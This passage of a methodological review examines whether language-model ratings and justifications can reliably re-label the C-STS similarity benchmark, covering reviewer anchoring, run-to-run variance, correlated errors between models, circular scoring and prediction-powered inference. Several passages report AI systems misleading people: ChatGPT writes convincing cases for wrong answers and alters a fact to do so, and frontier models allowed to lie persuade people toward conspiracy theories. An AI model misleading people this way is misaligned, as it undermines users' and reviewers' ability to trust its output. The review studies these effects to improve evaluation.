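| The passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Over all claims, the explanation was about as helpful as the passages (74% and 73%), and people took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. Only the right-hand column matters for finding errors, and there the explanation did worse than no help. Giving people both the explanation and the passages didn't clearly solve the problem, even though they spent as long on each claim as people who had only the passages.

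When people who saw only the explanation overruled a wrong one, the most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said that a true claim about where a man died and was buried was false, then gave facts that supported the claim. A C-STS rating of 1 with the explanation that both sentences mention two people would be just as easy to catch. People who also had the passages mostly relied on them instead of the explanation.

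Explanations for both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong, but lowered it when ChatGPT was right. They did no better than the passages alone because ChatGPT could often write a convincing case for the wrong side, a problem also seen in *EVADE*. In one instance, ChatGPT did so by changing a baseball manager's all-time ranking from fifth to third.

Newer models can also persuade people in either direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had several frontier models argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans. The models changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive. These were conversations with models that were allowed to lie, so an honest one-sentence justification may have a much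 smaller effect.

C-STS is also easier to check than Si and colleagues' claims, since the reader has two short sentences instead of ten long paragraphs. But a wrong suggestion can still mislead people on an easy task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations on one type of sample. People working alone misclassified 4% of those samples, while people with the AI's recommendations misclassified 32% to 35%. A warning about AI errors made little difference at that stage, but in the second phase of the experiment, people who had been warned misclassified 15% of these samples, compared with 24% for those who hadn't.

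### Seeing the rating first

These results suggest that a proposed rating can mislead a reviewer even without an explanation. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people correcting a model's scores anchor on the first number they see and, under time pressure, may simply approve it. If their corrections serve as examples for the model, the bias feeds back into its later scores. According to the page, an experiment found that this arrangement usually leads to "blind agreement" with the machine.

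Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people judge whether the probability of guilt in three criminal cases was high, medium or low. They had help from a fictitious AI, which was wrong about the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards. But only 16.7% of all participants accepted the wrong assessment. Most of the others who got it wrong chose an answer between the AI's and the correct one.

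Judging first protected people only until they saw the AI's wrong assessment. When the 74 people who had judged first saw it and had to confirm or change their answer, the share who were right fell from 66.2% to 43.2%. In a second experiment, with 260 people and a scale from 0 to 100, answers shifted about ten points toward the AI's wrong answer. Agudo and colleagues showed people no justifications, so the study measures the effect of a proposed rating alone.

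On a five-point scale, a reviewer who would have given a 5 but sees a 1 might settle on a 3. *Putting a human in the loop* found similarly partial corrections when people supervised an algorithm that predicted performance in percentiles. They adjusted 60% of the predictions that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of those with smaller errors. When they adjusted one of the badly wrong predictions, they moved it by only 9.6 percentiles on average.

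A re-rating project can reduce this problem by having reviewers record their own rating before they see the model's, and by keeping that first rating even if they later change their minds. The New Hampshire page proposes that people instead decide what information matters and leave a model to look for it in each text. For a counting item, a person could write down how many plates each sentence has, and the rating would follow from the rule.

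### How much a check leaves behind

Suppose a model rates 1,000 items and gets 100 wrong. Someone reads the justifications and flags 40 of the wrong ratings, along with 45 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Correct ratings | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

Precision is 40 / 85, or 47%, and recall is 40%. This check is useful, since 85 items picked at random would contain only eight or nine errors. If someone re-rates all the flagged items correctly, the error rate falls from 10% to 6%. But 60 errors remain among the 915 items that passed the check. That is 6.6% of them, only slightly better than the original 10%, so it would be a mistake to call those ratings verified.

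The result also depends on what the project does with the flagged items. Deleting all 85 would remove 40 wrong ratings but also 45 right ones. Replacing them with new ratings that are right 70% of the time would make about 60 of the 85 right, up from 45.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. On Ye and Durrett's artificial task, 86% of the answers with false explanations were wrong, but nearly half of all InstructGPT's answers there were wrong. If the check had the same detection rates on 1,000 ratings, of which only 100 were wrong, it would flag about 92 wrong ratings and 112 correct ones, for a precision of 45%. So a method that performs well on a weak model can produce mostly false alarms on a strong one.

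### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies measured whether justifications help a reader find wrong similarity ratings. To test this, a study would need to compare readers who see the justification with readers who see only the same sentences and rating. Otherwise, a reader who finds an error might have found it just by rereading the sentences.

The experiment would start with GPT-4o's or Claude's ratings on a sample of C-STS items. Two people who haven't seen those ratings would note the relevant details in each sentence and list every rating that the rubric allows, and a third person would settle any disagreements. A rating outside the list would count as wrong. Asking the model separately about the same details would help show whether it misread the sentences or misapplied the rubric. The sample should include items where the model's rating matches the dataset's label,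 since a match can be luck.

Each reader would then see one of four versions of an item.

| Version | What the reader gets | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | The sentences, condition, rubric and rating | How many errors rereading finds |
| B | The same, with the justification | What the justification adds |
| C | The same as B, with specific questions about the detail, the condition and the rubric | Whether better questions help |
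| D | The same as A, with justifications for this rating and a rival one | Whether a competing case makes readers more critical |

The readers would be the same model in a new session, a different model, and people. A model can judge all four versions in separate sessions, but a person would remember the item, so each person should see only one version of it. Half the people should record their own rating before they see the model's.

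Every reader would rank the items from most to least suspicious, and the researchers would count the real errors among, say, the top 85. A fixed number prevents a reader from looking better just by flagging more items. If readers find no more errors with version B than with version A, the justifications don't help with detection, and if they find fewer, the justifications make detection worse. The researchers should report results separately for explicit counts and open-ended conditions, because a false detail is much more likely to reveal the error on the counts.

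The errors should be ones the models made naturally. Planting random wrong ratings would take less work, but *VariErr NLI* points out that artificial errors tend to be easy to spot. Natural errors require a larger sample. With 100 wrong ratings, a recall of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points. If only 30 of those ratings involve a misread detail, the margin for that group is about 18 points, so the study could miss a sizable benefit. Researchers could find more such errors by oversampling items on which GPT-4o and Claude disagree, then weighting the results to match the whole dataset.

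## Do repeated runs and several models make the ratings more reliable?

A language model usually chooses its output partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. In the C-STS re-rating, GPT-4o and Claude each rated an item once, so the new labels don't show which ratings would have changed on another run.

### Asking the same model again

Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate 100 training items five times with the same prompt. Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs was 0.865, indicating high agreement. They don't say which distance rule they used to calculate alpha, and they report no repeat test for GPT-4o.

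The figures are much lower for other models and tasks. *Rating Roulette* ran three open models three times each on three benchmarks. The table shows two of the benchmarks: SummaC, where the models judge whether a summary is consistent with its source, and MT-Bench, where they judge which of two chatbots answered better.

| Alpha over three runs | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
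| DeepSeek-R1 (a distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Adding worked examples or step-by-step reasoning to the SummaC prompt didn't make any of the models more stable.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times per answer. The most stable models gave their most frequent rating 70% to 80% of the time, and some others only 40% to 50%. Two runs would match less often than that. If a model gives one number 75% of the time and the next number on the scale 25% of the time, two runs match with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%. Claude was steadier on C-STS, possibly because comparing the color of two dresses is a less vague task than rating the overall quality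 of a chatbot's answer.

Turning off the randomness, so that the model always picks its most likely output, makes every run identical but doesn't make the rating more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, doing so slightly lowered accuracy on SummaC, while a majority vote over three runs with the randomness left on raised it.

| Accuracy on SummaC (%) | One ordinary run | No randomness | Majority of three runs |
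|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a distilled version) | 69.8 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

If a provider reveals the probabilities a model assigns to each possible rating, averaging the ratings weighted by those probabilities gives a stable result from a single run. Girrbach and colleagues found that, for most models, this method was at least as good as an ordinary ten-point rating at picking the better of two answers.

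Averaging five runs might have raised Claude's correlation with the careful human ratings on C-STS from 66 to roughly 70, a worthwhile gain. This estimate assumes that the alpha of 0.865 used squared distances, in which case about 13.5% of the variation in Claude's ratings was noise between runs. Noise lowers a correlation, and the standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability. This gives 66 / √0.865, or about 71, as the most that any number of repeats could achieve. The correction is only approximate for rank correlations.

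### Why a repeated hallucination looks reliable

Repeating the run only removes errors that change from run to run. If a model mistakes the two pieces of cake for two plates every time it reads the sentence, it will wrongly give the pair a 1 on all five runs.

Tan, Sun and colleagues studied such errors in answers to factual questions in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They called an error self-consistent if a model's standard answer and 15 random samples were all wrong and meant the same thing. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

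They then tested several ways to detect each kind of error. A method that measures how much the samples vary had a ROC AUC (0.5 is chance) of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors don't vary across samples. A more informative result is that asking the model whether its own answer was true also worked less well for self-consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75 compared with 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent ones.

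High self-agreement can be nearly useless as a sign of accuracy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that students had collected from the GPT-4.1 family of models, with 50 samples per question. In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases. These questions are hard for a 2025 model answering without written reasoning, so the error rate is a poor guide to how often models misjudge sentence similarity.

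### What averaging can remove

A different model may not make the same mistake, which is the main reason to use several. How much this helps depends on how often their errors coincide. Suppose k raters have errors with the same variance s², and the errors of any two raters have correlation c. The variance of their mean error adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of cs² each, then divides by k²:

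variance of the mean error = s²(1 + (k − 1)c) / k.

The table gives this variance as a multiple of s².

| Error correlation c | 2 raters | 3 raters | 9 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

If the raters' errors are independent, averaging three ratings cuts the error variance to a third and the typical error (its square root) by 42%. If the correlation between their errors, c, is 0.6, the typical error falls by only 14%, and adding more raters can't bring the variance below 0.6s², where s² is the error variance of a single rater. The same calculation applies to repeated runs of one model, but c is usually high because the model makes the same misreadings in every run.

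Dividing s² by this variance gives the number of independent raters that would do as well:

effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1)c).

### How often models make the same mistakes

Several studies measured c. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) pooled 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping.

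| Panel | Source | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, general answers | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three models, answers from a safety dataset | Hossain and colleagues | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
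| 21 judge configurations | *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Models from different companies still make correlated errors, so combining them helps only to a limited extent. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found hardly any difference, and the three most correlated pairs in that study each combined models from different companies. One of these pairs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a correlation of 0.59. This is the closest published figure for the C-STS pair, which used an older Claude. At that correlation, two models are worth about 1.3 independent raters.

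These correlations are for right-or-wrong verdicts, so they may not carry over exactly to a five-point scale. Some of Kohli's shared "errors" may also be defensible, because the correct answer was whatever most of the 100 people chose, and they were divided on many of the items.

A panel with more independent errors isn't always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, which raised the effective number to 3.8. This panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the general answers, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone. The small models made different mistakes, but many more of them. Kohli's panel did worse than its best member on a second dataset (77.7% compared with 84.2%), while the *SynthAVE* panel beat all of its members. Someone re-rating a benchmark would need trusted labels to find out which model is best.

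### Which average worked best on C-STS

Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network on six versions of the new labels and compared its predictions with the human re-ratings.

| Ratings used as training labels | Spearman |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.88 |
| Claude | 71.95 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 72.21 |
| GPT-4o and the old human rating | 71.11 |
| Claude and the old human rating | 72.74 |
| All three | 73.10 |

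Adding GPT-4o's ratings to Claude's raised the score by 0.26 points. Adding the old human ratings instead raised it by 0.79, even though they agree with the re-ratings much less than GPT-4o's do. The formula suggests why. When two raters have different error variances, the variance of their mean is

(s₁² + s₂² + 2c s₁s₂) / 4.

If Claude's error variance is 1, averaging its ratings with those of an equally accurate model whose errors correlate with Claude's at c = 0.6 lowers the variance to 0.80. Averaging them instead with those of a crowd worker who has twice Claude's error variance but independent errors lowers it to 0.75. A less accurate rater can therefore be more useful to add if its errors are less correlated with Claude's.

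The differences between the scores are too small to prove this. Zhang and colleagues say the scores are averages but don't report how much they varied between training runs, and the test has only about 800 items. Rounding also puts the pairs at a disadvantage. When two ratings differ by one point, their average falls halfway between two labels, so rounding shifts it by half a point, while it never shifts an average of three ratings by more than a third. Keeping the fractions would have avoided this, since the network can predict any value.

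The scores also measure the network's predictions, not the accuracy of the labels. Random errors in the labels partly cancel out during training even without averaging, so averaging could improve individual labels more than the scores suggest. Errors that GPT-4o and Claude share don't cancel out, and the network can learn them.

The results lack a useful comparison between two runs of Claude and one run each of Claude and GPT-4o, which require the same number of ratings. If two runs of Claude also gave 72.21, the small gain from adding GPT-4o would come from reducing random noise rather than from anything specific to GPT-4o.

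### Ratings that are too high or too low

Pooling works better for reducing a model's general tendency to rate too high or too low. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the ratings of three judges that used different models, which reduced the average size of the bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. They measured bias as the gap between a judge's mean rating over the whole dataset and the human mean, so the errors on individual sentences may have shrunk by less.

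Averaging three judges would cut their biases by about 42% if those biases were independent and centered on zero, so the 37% reduction is close to the ideal. Some models rated too high and others too low, so their biases largely canceled. Part of the gain came from mixing prompts and scales as well as models. With prompts and scales held fixed, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Using more than three judges added little.

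The judges also agreed closely with each other (alpha of 0.97 for sentiment and 0.96 for toxicity). On toxicity, they agreed less well with the human average, at 0.91 to 0.94 depending on the prompt. This suggests that the judges differ from people in some of the same ways, which pooling their ratings can't correct.

### Is disagreement a better warning than a justification?

Two models' ratings can be averaged, and a gap between them can also mark an item for review. In the C-STS procedure, this would require no new ratings because both already exist.

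Kohli's results show how well disagreement among nine models predicts errors in their majority verdict. The majority verdict was wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items where all nine models agreed, and on 36.9% of the 681 items where at least one disagreed. Reviewing every item with any disagreement would catch about 90% of the errors, but those items make up 68% of the dataset, and their error rate is only moderately above the overall 28%. Reviewing only items where more models disagreed would reduce the number of items to check but miss more errors.

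Disagreement between models can also catch mistakes that repeated runs miss. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared ten answers from one model with ten from five small models, two from each. The mixed set was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It helped most where a model kept giving the same answer, and on tasks with a single correct answer. The tasks involved writing text rather than rating it, but C-STS items with explicit counts also have a single correct answer.

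Tan and colleagues give a reason to expect that a second model can expose errors that repeated runs miss. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same wrong answer. This is an optimistic estimate of how much a second model helps, because Llama is much larger than Qwen and an overlap counted only if Llama gave the wrong answer as consistently as Qwen did.

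None of these studies compares disagreement with written justifications. The closest is Ding's test of GPT-4.1 mini on 50 science questions. The model's agreement with itself correlated with being right at 0.31 and its stated confidence at 0.21, but the sample is too small to show which is the better predictor. In *EVADE*, the best review of explanations found 31 errors among 100 suspicious labels, about twice as many as expected by chance. Kohli's study had a smaller gain, from 28% to 36.9%, but the two can't be compared fairly because *EVADE* flagged about a ninth of its labels and Kohli's rule flags two-thirds of the items.

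Comparing the models' ratings and reading their justifications should catch different mistakes. If only Claude mistakes the cake for plates, its rating will differ from GPT-4o's, even if its justification is too vague to reveal the error. The difference won't show which model is wrong, though. If both models make the mistake, their ratings will match, and only a justification that mentions cake can reveal it.

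Researchers could directly test whether model disagreement or unconvincing justifications reveal more errors, using 1,000 C-STS items with trusted ratings. One reviewer would flag the 85 items with the largest gaps between GPT-4o and Claude, another would flag the 85 with the least convincing justifications, and the researchers would count the real errors in each set. They would need each model's separate ratings, because averaging hides disagreement. For example, ratings of 1, 3 and 5 average to the same label as three ratings of 3.

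## When can re-rated labels be trusted as an answer key?

How accurate re-rated labels need to be depends on how they are used. Training systems on them requires the least accuracy, using them to pick out items for people to review requires more, and making them the new answer key used to score systems requires the most.

Label errors matter least when the labels are used for training. A system learns from thousands of items, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel, as they seem to have done for the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on the old C-STS labels. For the same reason, an improvement in the network after re-rating is little evidence that any single label is right. Its score might rise about as much if re-rating corrected 2,000 labels and made 500 others wrong as if it corrected 1,500 and made none wrong.

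Flagging possible errors requires more of the model, but a person still makes the decision. If the model's rating doesn't sway the reviewer, a false alarm wastes only a minute or two of their time. A missed error leaves the benchmark no worse than before. Nakamura and colleagues recommend a similar workflow for coding political texts. Researchers first apply the written instructions by hand to a small random sample and fix anything unclear. They then confirm that the candidate models can follow the instructions, and have people review texts on which the models disagree before the models label the rest.

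When new labels replace the answer key, people usually don't check the individual items again. Every wrong label then lowers the scores of systems that answered correctly and raises the scores of any that made the same mistake.

### When the key and the system make the same mistakes

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and a language model writes the answer key and gets 100 of them wrong. Systems A and B each get 100 items wrong too. A resembles the model that wrote the key, and 50 of its errors fall on the same items as the key's errors. B's errors are unrelated to the key's, so only about 10 do. If k is the key's error rate, e the system's, and s the share of items that both get wrong,

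score = 1 − k − e + 2s.

| System | True accuracy | Errors shared with the key | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50 | 90% |
| B | 90% | 10 | 82% |
| A perfect system | 100% | 0 | 90% |
| The model that wrote the key | 90% | 100 | 100% |

A scores eight points higher than B although they are equally accurate, and it ties with a system that makes no mistakes. The errors of A and the key have a correlation of 0.44, which is lower than the 0.56 to 0.60 that leading models from different companies have reached. On a five-point scale the effect would be smaller, because two wrong ratings can differ.

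A milder form of the problem remains when people review only the items where the models and the old labels differ, as Nahum and colleagues did.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much a model's errors can depend on whose answers it is marking. Two models judged answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions, and Fiedler scored the judges by Youden's J, which is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.

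| Judge and subject | J on answers from Gemma 3 12B | J on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The gap in the top row can't be mainly due to a judge overlooking mistakes by models from its own family, because Mistral Large has almost the same gap in biology and Gemma 4's gap nearly disappears in mathematics. Whatever its cause, the gap has serious consequences. When Fiedler corrected both systems' scores using one shared estimate of the judge's error rates, the result in one subject favored the worse system with high confidence.

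### Has the model seen the old labels?

A model whose training data included a benchmark's labels could repeat them instead of rating the items. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, name this as a limitation of their experiments because they used SummEval and MT-Bench, which are popular and public.

C-STS came out in 2023, before GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so both models could have seen its labels in training. Neither model is likely to have memorized the old labels wholesale, because even the new averages, which include the old label, match it on only about 40% of items. A bigger worry would be that Claude, which came out in 2025, had seen Tu and colleagues' 2024 re-ratings. That would inflate the correlation of 66 meant to show how well Claude rates unfamiliar items.

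Researchers can use plainly wrong labels to test whether a model has already seen a benchmark's labels. In one C-STS pair, each sentence has a single tennis player, yet the old label for "number of people" was 3. Little in the sentences or the rubric would lead a model to that number. A researcher could collect a hundred such items and check whether the model gives the old label more often than other wrong numbers, then reword the sentences without changing the correct rating and repeat the test. If the model repeats the wrong labels only with the original wording, it has probably seen them.

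The C-STS test set allows another check, because its 4,732 labels were never released. Anyone who holds them could compare how closely a model agrees with the workers on the test items and on the public validation items, which were collected the same way. Clearly lower agreement on the test items would suggest that the model had been exposed to the public labels. For a benchmark with no hidden portion, researchers would have to write new items and pay people to rate them.

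### How to check a re-rating by hand

In Zhang and colleagues' manual check, 28 of 300 new ratings were one point off, which is 9.3%. With p for that share, n for the sample size and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The result is 6.5% to 13.2%, or about 930 to 1,870 ratings across all 14,176 re-rated items. This interval accounts only for chance in which 300 items were sampled. The true uncertainty is larger if the checkers were lenient toward the new ratings, or if two checkers would have disagreed on the same item.

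In a better check, the raters would therefore see the sentences, the condition and the rubric, but neither the old label nor the new one. At least two people would rate every item independently, and a third would settle differences. This costs twice as much per item, but it also gives a human baseline for judging the 9% figure.

The sample should combine items drawn at random from the whole dataset with extra items on which two models disagree or a model disagrees with the old label. Errors are more common among the disagreements, but checking only those can miss many errors. Suppose two models disagree on 3,000 of 10,000 items, and people check 200 of those and 200 of the other 7,000.

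| Group | Items | Wrong in the sample | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 3,000 | 50 of 200 (25%) | 750 |
| Models agree | 7,000 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 350 |
| Whole dataset | 10,000 | | 1,100 (11%) |

Almost a third of the errors are on items where the models agree. Pooling the 400 checked items would give an error rate of 15%, which is too high because disagreements are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each group by its real size gives 11%, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points.

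Reporting results for each type of condition takes a larger sample than people tend to expect. In a random sample of 300 C-STS items, about 50 would concern the "number of" something. If 5 of those were wrong, the confidence interval for the error rate would run from 4% to 21%, which is too wide to show whether the counting rule had helped. Oversampling that type from the start and weighting the results afterwards takes less work than enlarging the whole sample.

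### Could the model replace one of the human raters?

Once several people have rated a sample, researchers can compare the model with each of them. The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues turns this comparison into a yes-or-no decision. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Set one person's ratings aside. The other people are the panel.
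2. On each item, measure how far the model and the person set aside are from the panel. For numerical ratings, the distance is the root mean squared difference, √(mean of (rating − panel member's rating)²).
3. Let ρᶠ be the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the person, and ρʰ the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count toward both.
4. Test whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper. With d̄ = ρʰ − ρᶠ, s for the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and n items, the statistic is t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n).
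5. Repeat this for every person and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For example, three people rate an item 4, 5 and 5, and the model rates it 5. The model wins against the person who gave the 4, because it matches the other two exactly, and it ties with each of those two.

Whether a model passes depends heavily on the allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose ρᶠ is 0.80 and ρʰ is 0.85 for each of three people, so the model is slightly worse than all of them. With 100 items, t is −2.5 at an ε of 0.2, so the model passes, but only −0.8 at an ε of 0.1, so it fails. A pass therefore shows only that any loss from using the model is small enough to accept for the price, not that the model is better than a person.

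Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. None passed on SummEval or MT-Bench when the prompt had no worked examples. With four examples, two models passed on samples from SummEval, and Calderon and colleagues think the examples brought the models' scores closer to the human distribution. Asking for an explanation before the rating lowered performance in 45% of cases.

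The test requires the same people to rate all the items, which crowd workers rarely do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove that requirement. Their version repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the trio drops. Krippendorff's alpha R measures the agreement, and for groups of three the model passes if, allowing for sampling error,

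R(with the model) > R(people only) − 0.1 × (1 − R(people only)).

A model passes if swapping it in for a human rater increases disagreement by at most a tenth. Eighteen models, several of them from 2026, passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. The results depended most on the task. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among people was high (an alpha of 0.90), but swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro cut it to 0.57, and no model passed. On SummEval, the same swap raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65.

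One dataset, of small photographs, has known correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on it, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when human raters are mostly right, as they were here (94%), but weaker evidence that it works on a benchmark whose human ratings are in doubt. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when people hardly agree.

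When C-STS was created, three workers rated 100 items, which would be just enough for either test. But passing would show only that GPT-4o could replace one of those workers under the old instructions, and the re-rating was meant to improve on their work. A useful test would need about 300 new ratings, from three careful people applying the new rubric to 100 items.

### Correcting the average instead of the labels

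Sometimes a researcher needs only an average, such as a system's accuracy on a benchmark. *Prediction-powered inference* estimates it by combining model labels for many items with human labels for a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for a mean:

corrected mean = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ).

The left-hand sum averages the model's ratings f over N items that people haven't rated. The right-hand sum is the model's average error on the n items with human ratings Y. If the model's mean rating is 3.4, and on the human-rated items it is 0.3 too high on average, the corrected mean is 3.1. The 95% interval is

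corrected mean ± 1.96 √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N),

where σ² stands for variance. The method makes no assumption about how good the model is, but in this form the human-rated items must be a random sample from the same population. A set of items that people reviewed because the models disagreed would give the wrong correction.

The same formula can correct the circular scoring described earlier. For each item, let f be 1 if a system matches the model-written key and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if it matches the human label and 0 if not. System B scored 82% against the key. On a random sample with human labels, it would score about 82% against the key and 90% against the human labels, so the correction adds eight points. For System A the correction is about zero, so both systems end up at 90%, which is their accuracy against human labels.

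This has to be done separately for each system, because sharing one correction across systems led to Fiedler's reversed result. In C-STS, one set of human labels is enough for every system, because people rate the sentence pair itself. When a model judges free-form answers, people have to check a new sample for each system.

Adding the model's labels to the human ones can make the scores less precise. With human labels for 200 of the 1,000 items, the corrected scores of A and B have a margin of error of about 5 points, compared with about 4 when both systems are scored on the 200 human-labeled items alone. The model's key is wrong on 10% of items, which is too many to help measure a system that is also wrong on 10%. If the key were wrong on only 2% of 10,000 items and the system were right on 70%, using the key would reduce the margin from about 6 points to 2.

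*PPI++* (2023) gives the model's labels less weight when they are inaccurate, which fixes the cases where the original method does worse than human labels alone. Another method estimates how often the model accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, then solves for the true accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out conditions under which prediction-powered estimates are strictly more precise than estimates from that method. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to search results, where people label single documents but the score is calculated for a whole query. The C-STS papers report a Spearman correlation, which isn't an average, so the formula above doesn't apply to it directly.

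None of these methods improves a single label. After the correction, the answer key is wrong on exactly the same items as before.

### How annotation choices change conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how skipping such corrections affects researchers' conclusions. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets with 18 models and several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

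GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference for 26% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Where there was a real difference, the labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Averaging the error rates for the two kinds of hypothesis gives an overall risk of error of 31%, compared with about 50% for the smallest models. A researcher who wanted a false positive could nearly always get one by choosing the model and prompt, since at least one combination produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

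Labels assigned at random would have an overall risk of 53%, so the smallest models were hardly better than chance. The measure is also strict, since a small change in the labels can push a borderline result across the significance threshold, and the risk was highest for results near that threshold. The models are from 2025 or earlier and could give only very short answers, so newer ones should do better. But high accuracy didn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement among people didn't predict lower risk, and Baumann and colleagues found that passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee sound conclusions either.

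Using 100 human labels and no model labels cut false positives to around 10%. Correction methods related to prediction-powered inference also controlled false positives, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than uncorrected labels did.

Seemingly minor choices can also matter in a benchmark, where the wrong conclusion would be to name the wrong system as better. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among a judge's worked examples. Too many "yes" examples inflated accuracy on one video question-answering benchmark by 26.8 points, while too many "no" examples had no such effect. The C-STS prompt has one example for each of the five ratings, which is a sensible precaution, though the experiment covered only yes-or-no verdicts.

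Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to fix the models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try. For a re-rating, researchers should do the same with the method of combining ratings. Zhang and colleagues compared their six combinations on the same human re-ratings they drew their final test from. Choosing the best combination this way makes its score slightly higher than it would be on new items.

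### Items with more than one defensible rating

All of these checks assume that each item has a correct rating, or at least that a rater's single choice fairly summarizes what the rater thinks. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show what goes wrong when a single choice doesn't do this. They distinguish a forced choice, in which a rater picks one answer, from a *response set*, in which the rater marks every reasonable answer.

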